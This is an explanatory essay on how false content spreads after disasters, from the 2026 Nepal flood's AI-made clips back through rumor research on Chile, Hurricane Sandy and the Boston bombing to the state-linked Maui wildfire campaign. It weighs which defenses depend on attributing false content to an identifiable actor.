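# Unorchestrated AI misinformation after disasters, and what it means for defenses that depend on attribution

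## Defenses that look for the person or group behind false content

After an earthquake, storm or attack, people look online for news and find false pictures, videos and explanations alongside true ones. Governments and organized groups produce some of the false content, but much of it comes from people who have never met and share no plan. Any of them can now use generative AI (software that produces text, images or video from a short written request) to make footage of an event they did not see. Many of the defenses that platforms and governments have built since the 2016 US election start by identifying who is behind a falsehood. It is far from clear how much these defenses can do when falsehoods come from many people acting independently.

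The Himalayan flood of 26 August 2026 is a fairly typical case. The flood, probably caused by the collapse of part of a glacier, killed more than 1,000 people along the border between Nepal and Tibet and left over 4,000 missing, according to official figures cited in Facta's Italian fact-check, *Questo filmato non ritrae un elefante che salva una persona durante l’esondazione* (2026). A week after the flood, Atkinson examined what Facebook users were sharing in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*. One clip showed a wave hitting a village street, where a man briefly split into two people. Google's detection software found that the file contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to the output of its AI tools. Another clip, which had been online since at least May, showed a jet bombing a dam, under a caption that blamed the flood on sabotage and preemptively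 dismissed climate change as the cause. A third, which one Australian user posted with a request to pray for Nepal, showed an elephant pulling a man from the water. Atkinson reports no connection between the people who posted these clips.

AI did not make most of the fabrications about Nepal, according to Borkotoky (2026), in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*. One video of "flood victims" showed women playing dead, and its creator had uploaded it on 3 July with a laughing emoji. Other people linked it to floods in the Indian state of Assam later that month and then, as Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found, to the Nepal flood.

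Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of those who share it. Disinformation is misinformation that its maker or spreader knows to be false and uses to deceive. Usage varies, and *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study of 112 fakes checked by the charity Full Fact, uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods whose makers and sharers do not know they are false. A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on informally while they try to understand an uncertain event, and it may prove true. On these definitions, the elephant clip can change category each time someone new posts it, which makes it awkward to base a defense on intention.

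A threat model is a defender's description of who might cause harm, why, with what means and by what route. Attribution means establishing, with evidence, which person, group or state is responsible for a piece of false content or a campaign that spreads it. Some measures, such as sanctions, work only after attribution.

False content varies in how much harm it can cause. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of AI-text detectors on disaster messages, lists overloaded emergency services and misallocated resources among the harms that earlier research has associated with disaster misinformation. But Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 fakes, 15 of which concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies, had little or no potential to cause specific harm.

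### Actors, behavior and content

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, September 2019), which divides online deception into three parts. Manipulative actors deceive knowingly and hide who they are. Deceptive behavior covers the techniques that make a campaign look bigger than it is, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Harmful content is the message itself. François, who worked at the network-analysis company Graphika, observed that the American public worried about who was a Russian troll, while technology companies policed behavior and governments wanted rules about content.

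The case against starting from content rested mostly on free speech. Legislators struggle to define categories such as "hate speech" or "violent extremism", and human rights law protects a lot of the speech they would like to call harmful. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, the expert group that commissioned the paper urged policy makers to focus on bad actors and deceptive behavior and to avoid basing decisions on content. François was more moderate, and held that actors, behavior and content all matter and that regulators had exaggerated the role of content.

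This suited platforms because a company that removes accounts for how they behave does not have to rule on what is true. Facebook had begun to work this way in 2018, so the scheme mostly gave reasons and a common language to an existing practice. Facebook removed accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior, which means working together while hiding who they are or that they are connected. In March 2019 it took down 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people running them had coordinated and used fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored images of politicians in wheelchairs among the posts, but Facebook had not acted on those grounds. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) stated the general policy that the company acted on behavior, whoever the actors were and whatever they said.

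So this kind of removal does not strictly require a name, but it does require that the same person or group be behind many accounts. *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes a network controlled by the same individual or individuals, and reserves the word "coordinated" for "adversarial threat actors" with false identities. A shorter definition from Meta adds a strategic goal and makes fake accounts central. The person who asked for prayers for Nepal meets none of these conditions. Meta has reported removing more than 200 networks since 2017, including cyber espionage and organized harassment as well as influence campaigns.

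François said the scheme was meant for well-funded military, intelligence or campaign organizations rather than a lone troll in a bedroom. The account of deceptive behavior has the same limit. François wrote that the purpose of such behavior is to let a few actors have the apparent impact of many, but after a disaster there often are many actors spreading false content.

One of François's examples shows why defenders cannot assume a crowd is genuine. On 11 September 2014, a set of apparently unconnected Twitter accounts spread false news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, using videos, a website and alarming messages to officials and the press. Officials recognized the hoax fairly quickly. It became clear only later that the accounts were working together to imitate a spontaneous local panic, and the platforms and the US government took a few more years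 to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had run them. Even though there was a real culprit to find, checking the content protected people before anyone had identified who was responsible.

Alexandre Alaphilippe, executive director of EU DisinfoLab, proposed a fourth part, distribution, in Brookings' 2020 paper *Adding a 'D' to the ABC disinformation framework*. It covers how a platform's recommendations, advertising and network structure determine what reaches people. Facebook's recommendation algorithm, for example, had promoted a French white supremacist group's pages until the group had nearly half a million followers. Alaphilippe warned that defenders who ignored distribution would keep responding to one case after another, and he asked platforms to give researchers independent access to audience data. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* instead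 extended the scheme with degree and effect. Alaphilippe's examples still involve actors with a purpose, but distribution depends on them less than the other parts of the scheme do, because a system that promotes striking flood footage can promote it no matter who posts it.

### The 2023 threat model for language models

Early work on generative AI assumed the same kind of adversary. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023) examined how propagandists might use text generators. The report came from researchers at Georgetown University, the AI company OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. It defines an influence operation as any hidden or deceptive attempt to sway what a chosen audience thinks. Under this definition, the message can be true or false and anyone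 can send it, but there must be a sender with an aim.

They then considered each of François's three parts, which are actors, behavior and content. Cheap text would bring in more actors and favor firms that sell propaganda. Campaigns would grow, and tactics such as personal conversation with each target would become affordable. Content would improve. It would also be harder to trace, because investigators often caught campaigns by their copied-and-pasted wording, and a language model can phrase every post differently.

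For defenses the group borrowed the "kill chain" from security work, which lists the steps an attacker must complete so that a defender can try to break one of them. A propagandist needs a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, a means of distributing the results, and an audience that will believe them. Against each step the group set possible measures:

- **Building the model:** developers could make models more sensitive to facts, or plant traces in the training data that make the output detectable.
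- **Access:** AI companies could restrict how customers use their models.
- **Distribution:** platforms could demand proof that a poster is a person, or adopt common standards for recording where content came from.
- **Belief:** institutions could teach media literacy.

The group endorsed none of these in particular and expected no single one to suffice.

The report partly reflects the time when it was written. It deliberately excluded images and video, and it treated the arrival of easy-to-use public text tools as an open question. Several of its measures, including media literacy, would work on a falsehood from anybody. But its assumption that an attacker needs all four steps is outdated for disasters. With the Nepal material, one person made a clip and strangers with other purposes distributed it weeks or months later. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) still uses a similar model, dividing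 AI disinformation into five stages, from profiling the targets to evading attribution, although it does not claim that campaigns literally follow that order.

### Four kinds of participant

Unorchestrated content is content that many people make and spread separately, with no common plan or direction. Their reasons differ, and four kinds are worth distinguishing.

A sincere sharer believes the content, or does not doubt it enough to check. The day after the Nepal flood, a Facebook user posted before-and-after pictures of a ruined town. The caption reflected on watching distant suffering on a screen, said of the flood videos, "It looks almost unreal," and asked readers to pray. In another *Fact Check* (2026), Lead Stories ran both pictures through OpenAI's verification tool and found watermarks showing that OpenAI's software had made them. A caption is only indirect evidence of sincerity,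 but nothing in this one suggests that the user meant to deceive.

Hobbyists make clips for fun and often label them as AI-made. In October 2025, an Instagram account with an "AI-generated profile" label posted a view of a hurricane from a plane window, tagged as AI-made. Eleven months later, a TikTok account presented it as the eye of Hurricane Polo. Within four days, Lead Stories traced the clip to its original poster, who had hidden nothing (*Fact Check*, September 2026). Similarly, on 30 November 2026, an X account presented a clip of downtown San Francisco under water as real, and Lead Stories found the clip on TikTok with an AI label. The maker of the hurricane clip also advertised the software and invited AI companies to get in touch, so a hobby can also be partly a business.

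An account that posts for income practices engagement farming, which means posting whatever draws views and reactions to gain followers or money. Some platforms pay such accounts directly. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think teams working for money, with no political goal, probably made at least some of the partisan fakes in their sample. Such a team is organized internally but shares no plan with the other accounts.

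Partisans use content that is already circulating. Whoever presented months-old footage of a bombed dam as proof of sabotage in Nepal only had to add a new caption.

Several of these people can use the same clip, and its origin may never become clear. An Indian and a Bangladeshi news site both posted the elephant clip on 9 August, more than two weeks before the Nepal flood. Atkinson treats it as a real incident in India, while Facta and Borkotoky call it AI-made or very probably so. Full Fact could not verify where it came from. All of them could see that the clip was older than the flood and so could not show it, and Full Fact's *Clip of elephant rescuing man does not show this week’s flood* (2026) reported this one day after the flood.

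### Two claims about motive and planning

One could conclude that threat models that assume a motive fail, because a crowd gives the defender no motive to analyze. A weaker claim is that people in the crowd have motives but no shared plan, so identifying one of them removes little of the false content.

The strong claim looks doubtful. Koeppel (2024), in *Online Content is a Commodity*, names money, power and entertainment as what people gain from disinformation, and those motives cover three of the four kinds of participant. Concern for others covers most of the fourth. A platform that knows some people post for money can also cut off that money without learning who they are. The claim has some support, though, because motives are hard to judge from outside. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, a survey of detection methods, concede that intent usually can't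 be verified directly. They also note that many posts may converge on one topic simply because something has happened, which is always the case after a disaster.

The weaker claim fits the Nepal posts better, but it could still turn out wrong. If a few accounts supply most of the audience, removing them would greatly reduce it. Among the 112 British fakes, 22 drew at least a million views each, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, was among the people who shared some of the fakes. Musk posts under his own name, so attribution isn't the obstacle there. The claim also fails when an apparent crowd is really a campaign, as in Louisiana. Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, a survey by Google staff, that removing accounts suits a campaign by sophisticated actors, while a story that spreads because it plays on existing fears needs a different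 response.

The table sorts the common defenses by whether they depend on identifying the actor. Several of those that don't need somebody to judge whether the content is true, which the arguments of 2019 discouraged platforms from doing. Adding friction to sharing requires neither identifying the actor nor judging the content, but it slows true posts along with false ones.

| Defense | Identified actor needed? | What the defender must know |
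|---|---|---|
| Removing a network for coordinated inauthentic behavior | Partly | That the same people control the accounts; their names are optional |
| Sanctions or public exposure | Yes | Which state, group or person is responsible |
| Legal penalties for false posts | Yes | Who posted, one person at a time |
| Stopping payments to an account | Only the account | That the account broke the payment rules |
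| Watermarks and provenance data (information in or attached to a file that records how it was made and edited) | No | Which tool made the file, or how it changed |
| Fact-checks and official rumor pages | No | Whether the claim is true |
| Community Notes (corrections that X users write and rate) | No | Whether the post misleads, in the raters' view |
| Friction (a small delay or extra step before sharing) | No | Nothing about the poster or the claim |
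| Changes to feed ranking | No | Which signals push a post upward |

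## Rumors after disasters before generative AI: Chile, Hurricane Sandy and the Boston bombing

On 15 January 1934 an earthquake killed between 7,253 and 20,000 people in India, mostly in Bihar province, and about 8,500 in Nepal. Mahatma Gandhi called it divine punishment for the sin of untouchability, and the poet Rabindranath Tagore publicly rejected this as unscientific. The social psychologist Jamuna Prasad collected rumors about the earthquake through interviews, observation and newspapers, according to *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary*, the introduction to *Acts of Aid*, a history of the relief effort. Prasad concluded that rumors are a group phenomenon and can't be explained by studying individuals apart from the crowd.

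The psychologist Leon Festinger later made this material famous. He claimed that the rumors came from places that had felt the shock but suffered no damage, where people were afraid without an obvious cause and circulated alarming stories that justified the fear. But in Patna, where Prasad began collecting, many houses lay in ruins, and the district recorded almost 150 deaths. Festinger had inferred people's motive from a mistaken account of their circumstances, and it is still easy to make that mistake with strangers' posts.

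### Importance, ambiguity and joint problem-solving

The best-known rule about rumor comes from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), which viewed rumor as an individual experience and did not take up Prasad's work. They wrote it as a formula:

R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence about it is. Because i and a are multiplied, a rumor needs both. People don't spread rumors about things that don't matter to them or things they already know for certain. Neither i nor a has an agreed unit, so the formula can predict whether rumor will increase or decrease, but not by how much.

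The formula has no term for the person who starts the rumor. Defenders can't change how important an earthquake is, but they can reduce ambiguity by giving people reliable information quickly, without knowing who is spreading the rumor. American "rumor clinics" tried this during the Second World War. *Loose Lips*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a clinic in Boston that printed rumors and refuted them with facts from local experts, while volunteer "rumor wardens" listened for new ones in places such as hair salons and cafes. More than 50 other clinics opened within a year, but their popularity isn't evidence that they worked.

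The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani had a more sympathetic view of rumor. The US government had imprisoned him in a camp for Japanese Americans in California during World War II, and people there used rumors to cope with not knowing what would happen to them. He came to see rumor as joint problem-solving, in which people who lack trustworthy news pool what they have heard, propose explanations and argue about them. Researchers now call this collective sensemaking. The group builds its explanation of an uncertain event from scraps of evidence and existing beliefs, and the result can be true, false or a mix of the two.

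Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, whose group did much of the later research, prefers "rumor" to "misinformation" because the word lets researchers discuss a claim "before you know intent and before you know veracity", as Starbird said in the Pulitzer Center's *The Rumor Clinic* (2024). In the first hours after a disaster, defenders usually don't know the intent behind a claim or whether it is true.

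### Chile, 2010: a crowd that questioned rumors

Prasad had to ask people what they had heard, but by 2010 researchers could collect millions of timestamped public messages. These records suited crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology during disasters and other emergencies.

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Chile at 3:34 a.m. on 27 February 2010. The earthquake and the tsunami that followed killed nearly 560 people. Marcelo Mendoza, Barbara Poblete and Carlos Castillo studied the response on Twitter in *Twitter under crisis* (2010) and repeated the detailed counts in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013). They gathered 4,727,524 tweets from 716,344 users over four days, including all tweets from accounts in Santiago's time zone and others containing relevant place names and hashtags.

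From these, Mendoza and colleagues picked seven claims that reliable sources had confirmed and seven that had turned out false. Each had attracted roughly 1,000 tweets or more. They discarded identical reposts and sorted the remaining tweets by whether the writer affirmed the claim, denied it or questioned it. For the true claims, 97.1 percent of the classified tweets affirmed the claim and 0.3 percent denied it. For the false ones, 32.3 percent affirmed, 53.8 percent denied and 13.9 percent questioned. They concluded that Twitter's users worked like a "collaborative filter", and suggested that software could warn readers when many others were questioning a claim. Such a warning would not require knowing who had started the claim.

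The results varied widely between rumors, however. A false report of a tsunami warning in Valparaíso drew 605 of the 836 denials. Across the other six rumors, about 52 percent of tweets affirmed the rumor and 26 percent denied it. The crowd did worst on a rumor of looting in parts of Santiago, which 218 tweets affirmed and 2 denied. Looting had taken place in another city, Concepción, so the Santiago story may have sounded plausible.

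One of the true claims was that a tsunami had hit the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao. Twitter users reported it while the authorities were still unaware of it or disregarding it, and the tsunami proved to be among the most destructive parts of the disaster. A rule that removed everything officials had not confirmed would have removed these reports.

Building a working detector from the crowd's doubts was also difficult. Castillo and colleagues trained programs on 288 newsworthy topics from ordinary English-language Twitter, which paid raters had judged for credibility. The programs used signals such as question marks, links, emotional words and the shape of the repost chains. The best one classified 61.8 percent of the topics correctly, compared with 52.8 percent for always guessing the more common category. The labels also reflected what raters found believable, which can differ from what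 was true.

In the comments on iRevolutions' *Veracity of tweets during a major crisis* (2010), one reader welcomed the result but pointed out that it did not cover a rumor that bad actors planted on purpose, and worried that the Chilean rumors could serve as a blueprint for one.

### Hurricane Sandy, 2012: thirty accounts and eight pictures

Hurricane Sandy reached the New York area on 29 October 2012. People shared fake pictures of a shark swimming in a flooded street, a shark in New Jersey and a storm over the New York skyline. In *Faking Sandy* (2013), Gupta, Lamba and colleagues searched about 1.8 million tweets that mentioned the hurricane for eight such images, which they identified mainly from a *Guardian* list of real and fake pictures. They found 10,350 tweets with links to the fakes, from 10,215 users.

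About 86 percent of these tweets were reposts, and posts by 30 users drew 90 percent of the reposts, or roughly 8,000 of 8,900. The images had been on Twitter for about 12 hours before their circulation jumped on the evening of 29 October, because a few accounts drew a great many reposts.

This is the best evidence from the period that removing individual accounts can make a substantial difference after a disaster. If Twitter had limited those 30 accounts in time, far fewer people might have seen the fake shark pictures. Twitter would not have needed to know who owned the accounts, but it would have needed to know that the pictures were fake. A rule against coordinated behavior might not have applied, because Gupta and colleagues did not show that the 30 accounts were connected. The data also don't show whether other popular accounts would have taken their place. And the 30 were much easier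 to identify after the storm than during those first 12 hours.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether a program could recognize the fakes, using equal numbers of tweets with real and fake images. Using only information about the user, such as follower numbers, account age and whether Twitter had verified the account, the two programs they tried scored 53 and 56 percent, little better than guessing. Using features of the tweet itself, one of them scored 97 percent. That score overstates how well the method works because many of the tweets were copies of one another, as the researchers acknowledged, so a program could do well by recognizing text it had already seen. The poor results from user information suggest that people who shared fakes looked much like people who shared genuine photographs.

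They also compared the reposts with Twitter's follower network. Only 11 percent of the links between a reposter and the original poster matched a follower relationship, so the researchers inferred that people in a crisis repost what they find through search and trending topics. If so, the platform's own distribution is important. But Twitter's data generally credit a repost to the original author even when the reposter saw it through a friend, so the figure probably understates the role of personal networks.

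*Faking Sandy* calls the spread of these images malicious, but the study measured how the images circulated and collected no evidence of motive. Some people who posted a shark picture may have believed it was real, and others may have found it funny. Social media users also "raced to question and debunk the fakes", according to The Conversation's *How many fake Sandy pictures were really shared on social media?*, and the study may have counted people who linked to a fake to debunk it.

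### The Boston Marathon bombing, 2013: corrections that came late

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 264. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) used the attack to test whether crowds correct themselves. They collected about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts over six days and chose three false rumors. For each rumor, they read and labeled every distinct tweet that their search terms found, then applied the same label to all of its copies.

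| False rumor | Tweets repeating it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 | It continued at a low level after corrections had faded |
| US special forces or security contractors carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 | It returned even after police had caught the surviving suspect |
| A missing student was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 | It ended within hours of the official naming of the suspects |

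The first rumor grew out of a correct NBC News report, at about 6:30 p.m., that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user assumed that the child was a girl who had been running. Within minutes, another user attached a photograph of a girl in a race. Starbird and colleagues judged that this second user was deliberately spreading a falsehood.

In this case, researchers could identify the account that added the picture. Its tweet drew only 33 reposts in their data. Many different people wrote the other 90,000 or so tweets, in many different wordings, and most of them probably meant to express grief. If Twitter had removed the original post after an hour, nearly all of the rumor would have remained.

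The second rumor began with genuine photographs. After the FBI released images of exploded backpacks, users of the forums 4chan and Reddit searched pictures of the crowd for people with similar bags. They found two men in matching clothes, one wearing a cap with an emblem that some people took for the Navy SEALs' logo. Others later said the men worked for a private security company. People used all these versions to argue that the bombing was a "false flag", an attack that the US government had staged or carried out while blaming someone else. Those who posted corrections mostly criticized the speculation among themselves and didn't engage with the people who believed it.

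The third rumor harmed a family that was already in distress. Sunil Tripathi, a student at Brown University, had been missing since 16 March, and his family had been using social media to look for him. On 18 April the FBI published blurry pictures of two suspects. Within hours a former classmate tweeted that Tripathi resembled one of them, and Reddit users took up the idea. At first Twitter users repeated it only one to three times a minute. Then, shortly before 3 a.m., two users wrote that the Boston police had named Tripathi. The police had not, but the rate jumped from 40 tweets in ten minutes to 4,690, and some traditional news organizations repeated the claim. At about 6:45 a.m. the FBI named the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. On 23 April searchers found the body of Tripathi, who had died weeks before the bombing.

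Outages in the data collection make it hard to reconstruct exactly how this rumor ended, but Starbird and colleagues could see corrections starting to overtake the false claim before the official announcement. The announcement then completed that shift. The response to Hurricane Helene in 2024 provides fuller evidence on official corrections. In all three cases, the corrections rose and fell roughly along with the rumor but arrived later and in smaller numbers.

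Starbird and colleagues contrasted their Boston ratios with a ratio of about one to one in Chile, but the Chilean figures count each wording once, while the Boston figures count every repost. If 10,000 people repost a falsehood and ten people each write their own denial, denials lead by ten to one under the Chilean method, and the falsehood leads by a thousand to one under the Boston method. The Boston method is better for estimating what readers encountered. The difference in counting means that the Chilean crowd may not have been as much wiser as the ratios imply, and the Santiago looting rumor suggests the same.

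Other work on the same events supports the gloomier view. University at Buffalo researchers examined more than 20,000 tweets about two false rumors from Sandy and two from Boston, as Nealon reported in *During disasters, active Twitter users likely to spread falsehoods* (2018). Security Magazine, which covered the study under the same title, reported that 86 to 91 percent of the active users spread the rumors and nearly as many did nothing to correct them. These percentages exclude anyone who doubted a rumor but stayed silent.

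A good reputation was not much protection against spreading rumors either. Gupta, Lamba and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru found that rumors and fakes made up 29 percent of the 20 most popular tweets about the Boston bombing, apparently ranked by shares. The Daily Dot reported that many verified and well-regarded accounts had helped spread them. The people behind these accounts were easy to identify, and most had just made a mistake.

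Starbird had expected the crowd to correct its own rumors, but gave up that idea after seeing rumors make up a growing share of the online discussion of crises between 2013 and 2015. X later built a formal system for crowd correction, called Community Notes.

### Mass shootings, and the mixing of crowds and campaigns

Starbird's group kept finding stories very similar to the Boston false-flag story after other attacks. Starbird at first told students to ignore them, but later studied them in *Examining the Alternative Media Ecosystem through the Production of Alternative Narratives* (Starbird, 2017). Starbird collected 58 million tweets about shootings between January and early October 2016, and kept the 99,474 that used terms such as "false flag", "hoax" or "crisis actor", meaning someone supposedly hired to play a victim.

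The arguments were much the same from one attack to the next, but the supposed culprits varied. After the nightclub shooting in Orlando, Florida, writers blamed the US government, claiming it wanted to incriminate Muslims. After the attack in Munich, one widely shared article blamed Zionists. After a mall shooting in Washington State, writers blamed the government again, claiming it wanted an excuse to restrict guns.

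Starbird mapped the websites that the tweets linked to, to see where the stories came from. The map connected two sites if the same people had shared both. After Starbird removed social networks and rarely cited pages, 117 sites remained in the connected part of the map. Starbird then read each site and classified its purpose and politics. No one else classified the sites, and Starbird, who leans left and considers the stories false, noted that this could have affected the results. The map's connections also depend on only 1,372 of the 15,150 users who shared links, because the rest shared just one site.

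Many sites promoted conspiracy theories on a range of subjects. Boyes (2017) summarizes their motives as true belief, profit from visitors and, for the smallest group, political interest. Only two of the mapped sites openly belonged to the Russian government, but most carried material that supported its interests. This could be because Moscow directed them, because poorly funded sites copy free articles from one another, or because their owners shared Russia's dislike of Western governments. Automated accounts made the explanation even harder to determine. *Alternative Narratives of Crisis Events* (Nied, Stewart and colleagues, 2017), a study of more than 11,000 accounts that questioned the official story of two attacks in 2015, notes how common automated accounts were.

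Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, tried to sort out these mixtures by comparing three cases, all of which had some connection to Russia's information apparatus:

- **Orchestrated:** staff at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm behind the Louisiana chemical hoax, ran more than 3,000 accounts. About 300 of them posed as American activists on the left and right, and these drew 85 percent of the reposts of the agency's English-language tweets.
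- **Cultivated:** a campaign against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria, relied heavily on activists who seemed sincere. State media interviewed and promoted some of them, but the researchers found little evidence that any government was giving them orders.
- **Emergent:** people who believed in staged shootings began theorizing after each new attack without waiting for a signal. Russian and Iranian state outlets, among others, supplied articles that kept the theories going.

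The same study shows how much attribution can achieve in each situation. Once investigators had identified the troll farm's accounts, Twitter could act against all of them. The communities those accounts had joined still existed, since American activists had started the Black Lives Matter movement about 18 months before the troll farm first tweeted about it. Exposing a state broadcaster's role in the criticism of the White Helmets would leave most of the critical accounts in place, and there was hardly anyone to expose behind the shooting theories.

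Even specialists have failed to tell an organized campaign from a crowd. Starbird's group had published a study of arguments about Black Lives Matter before Congress released a list of the troll farm's accounts, which included some that the study had featured as examples. The researchers had read these accounts' tweets closely and taken them for American activists. They also warned that people may coordinate through private messages that outsiders never see. A finding that a rumor had no organizer is therefore always provisional. Measures that work against both crowds and campaigns are more useful when defenders cannot tell which one they face.

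### False facts and faulty frames

Starbird and collaborators have since revisited the early research and changed their account of what goes wrong. "People aren't just misled by bad facts or false evidence," Starbird said in a keynote that Pistorius describes in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation* (2026). "They're also misled through faulty frames." The researchers describe sensemaking as an exchange between evidence and frames. Evidence, according to Brewminate's *Misinformation is more than just bad facts*, includes whatever people see, read and hear. A frame is the mental structure they use to interpret it, such as the expectation that governments stage attacks. The frame directs attention to some evidence and gives it a meaning, and new evidence can lead people to adjust or drop the frame.

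This distinction explains the older cases. People who believed in the shark during Hurricane Sandy had a sound frame, since the flooding was serious, but bad evidence. Those who accused the men with backpacks had real photographs but interpreted them through a bad frame. The blog post *frames for collective sensemaking* recounts Starbird's main example, "Sharpiegate" in the 2020 US election. Some voters in Arizona noticed that the felt-tip pens at polling places bled through their ballots. The bleed-through was real, but it did not stop the machines from counting the votes. Because Donald Trump and others had spent months predicting a rigged election, some of his supporters took the ink as a sign of fraud and described it online, where others added similar experiences.

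Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron, in *What is going on?* (2025), developed this idea in detail using 479 tweets sampled from 1.8 million about Arizona's 2022 election. They argue that people are misled mostly when they interpret often accurate evidence through a politically charged frame. Twitter suited the study because users who quote or comment on a post leave a visible record of how they reinterpret it.

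Starbird also uses the term participatory disinformation for a story that public figures, influencers and ordinary people build together. The leading figures may know that the story is false, while most participants don't. Attribution could then identify the leading figures, many of whom speak under their own names, but it would do nothing about the thousands of sincere reports that the story prompted.

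Checking the evidence may therefore not be enough to correct a rumor. A fact-checker would have found the backpack photographs authentic. To correct the rumor, someone would have had to explain what the men were doing there. In a 2023 essay, Starbird concluded that the answer to widespread misinformation is "not better facts, but better frames".

The Boston rumors fit this fairly well. The accusation against Tripathi offered a culprit, and people dropped it when the FBI identified other suspects. The false-flag rumor survived the same announcement because its believers expected the government to blame someone else. New information does not necessarily make people abandon such a frame. After the Orlando shooting, believers debated whether the attack was a hoax or a false flag, and they settled on a false flag because it fit the emerging evidence better, while keeping the assumption behind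 both theories.

But this is an interpretation of past cases, and none of these studies tested whether a correction that offers a new frame works better than one that only supplies facts. Allport and Postman's formula explains the end of the Tripathi rumor about as well, because naming the suspects removed the ambiguity. The detailed work on frames also concerns elections, where politicians had months to prepare people's expectations. Earthquakes come without warning, so politicians can't do the same, but people can still apply a frame they already have, as in the caption that blamed the Nepal flood on sabotage.

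Telling people which frame to use is uncomfortable because it is closer to persuasion than showing that a photograph is old. The officials who do it may also be wrong, as the Chilean authorities were about the tsunami at Iloca and Duao. A more modest approach would be for officials to explain early on which confusing things people are likely to see and why they happen, as with printed advice that ink may show through a ballot. Officials would need some knowledge of what people fear, but they wouldn't need to know who will post about it.

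### What Twitter could not show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Twitter, where messages were public and easy to collect, unlike private messages or most conversations on Facebook. Even on Twitter, researchers searched by keyword and missed posts that used other words. At busy times the Boston collection captured at most 50 tweets a second, and it sometimes failed altogether.

The researchers also chose which rumors to study, usually large ones that had already proved false, so the studies can't show what share of disaster news was false. In Chile, according to Castillo and colleagues, a large majority of the news on Twitter was true, and false rumors were harder to find than true reports. Reposts also don't show how many people saw a claim, believed it or acted on it, or why anyone shared it.

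Researchers would find it hard to repeat this work today. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Much of the evidence about AI-made fakes comes instead from examples that fact-checkers happened to collect, like the 112 British fakes. Such a collection can show who posted a particular clip and how many views it had, but usually not how much of the total spread depended on a few accounts, which Gupta and colleagues could measure for the Sandy photographs.

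## The Maui wildfires of 2023: AI images traced to a state-linked campaign

After the Maui wildfires of August 2023, researchers traced AI-generated images to an organized group, which is rarely possible after a disaster. The fires broke out on 8 August, burned through the Hawaiian town of Lahaina and killed at least 115 people. Within days, accounts on dozens of websites and platforms claimed that the US government had set the fires to test a "weather weapon". Many of the posts included AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (April 2024) attributes the posts to a group the company calls Storm-1376 and links to the Chinese Communist Party. Other researchers call the group Spamouflage or Dragonbridge.

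### A large campaign with a small audience

Microsoft counted posts in at least 31 languages. They included Igbo, Odia and Guarani, according to a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. One of the AI images appeared in a Dutch post on Reddit.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 85 accounts on 14 platforms posting nearly identical text, which claimed that the British intelligence service MI6 had exposed the weapon (Wang and Xu, 2023, *Pro-China Disinformation Campaign Claims US Started Maui Fires*). The earliest version it found appeared on the Chinese site 163.com on 14 August, at least two days before any version in another language. One Korean article still had Chinese text at the bottom. Many posts contained the same stray string, "starter2023-08-14 18:53", as if copied from one original. The videos reused a TikTok clip about an explosion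 in Chile three months earlier.

Few people seem to have noticed the campaign. Wang and Xu found 40 views in total on the platforms that displayed view counts. The true audience was larger, because several platforms, such as Medium and Quora, displayed none. Wang and Xu also counted 564 likes, comments and reposts across the campaign, but that total probably overstates genuine interest. One Korean tweet had no likes but 341 reposts, all from Arabic-language accounts, and more than 90 replies, most of them irrelevant compliments that apparently came from bots. If the total includes that tweet's reposts and replies, they make up more than three-quarters of it.

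Microsoft put its findings on Chinese AI content under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". The evidence that the content failed to sway people is mainly that the posts got little attention, since neither Microsoft nor NewsGuard reported measuring what readers believed. The AI images may not have spread beyond the campaign at all. Microsoft said that only the campaign's accounts appeared to use them, which helped to link the accounts to each other.

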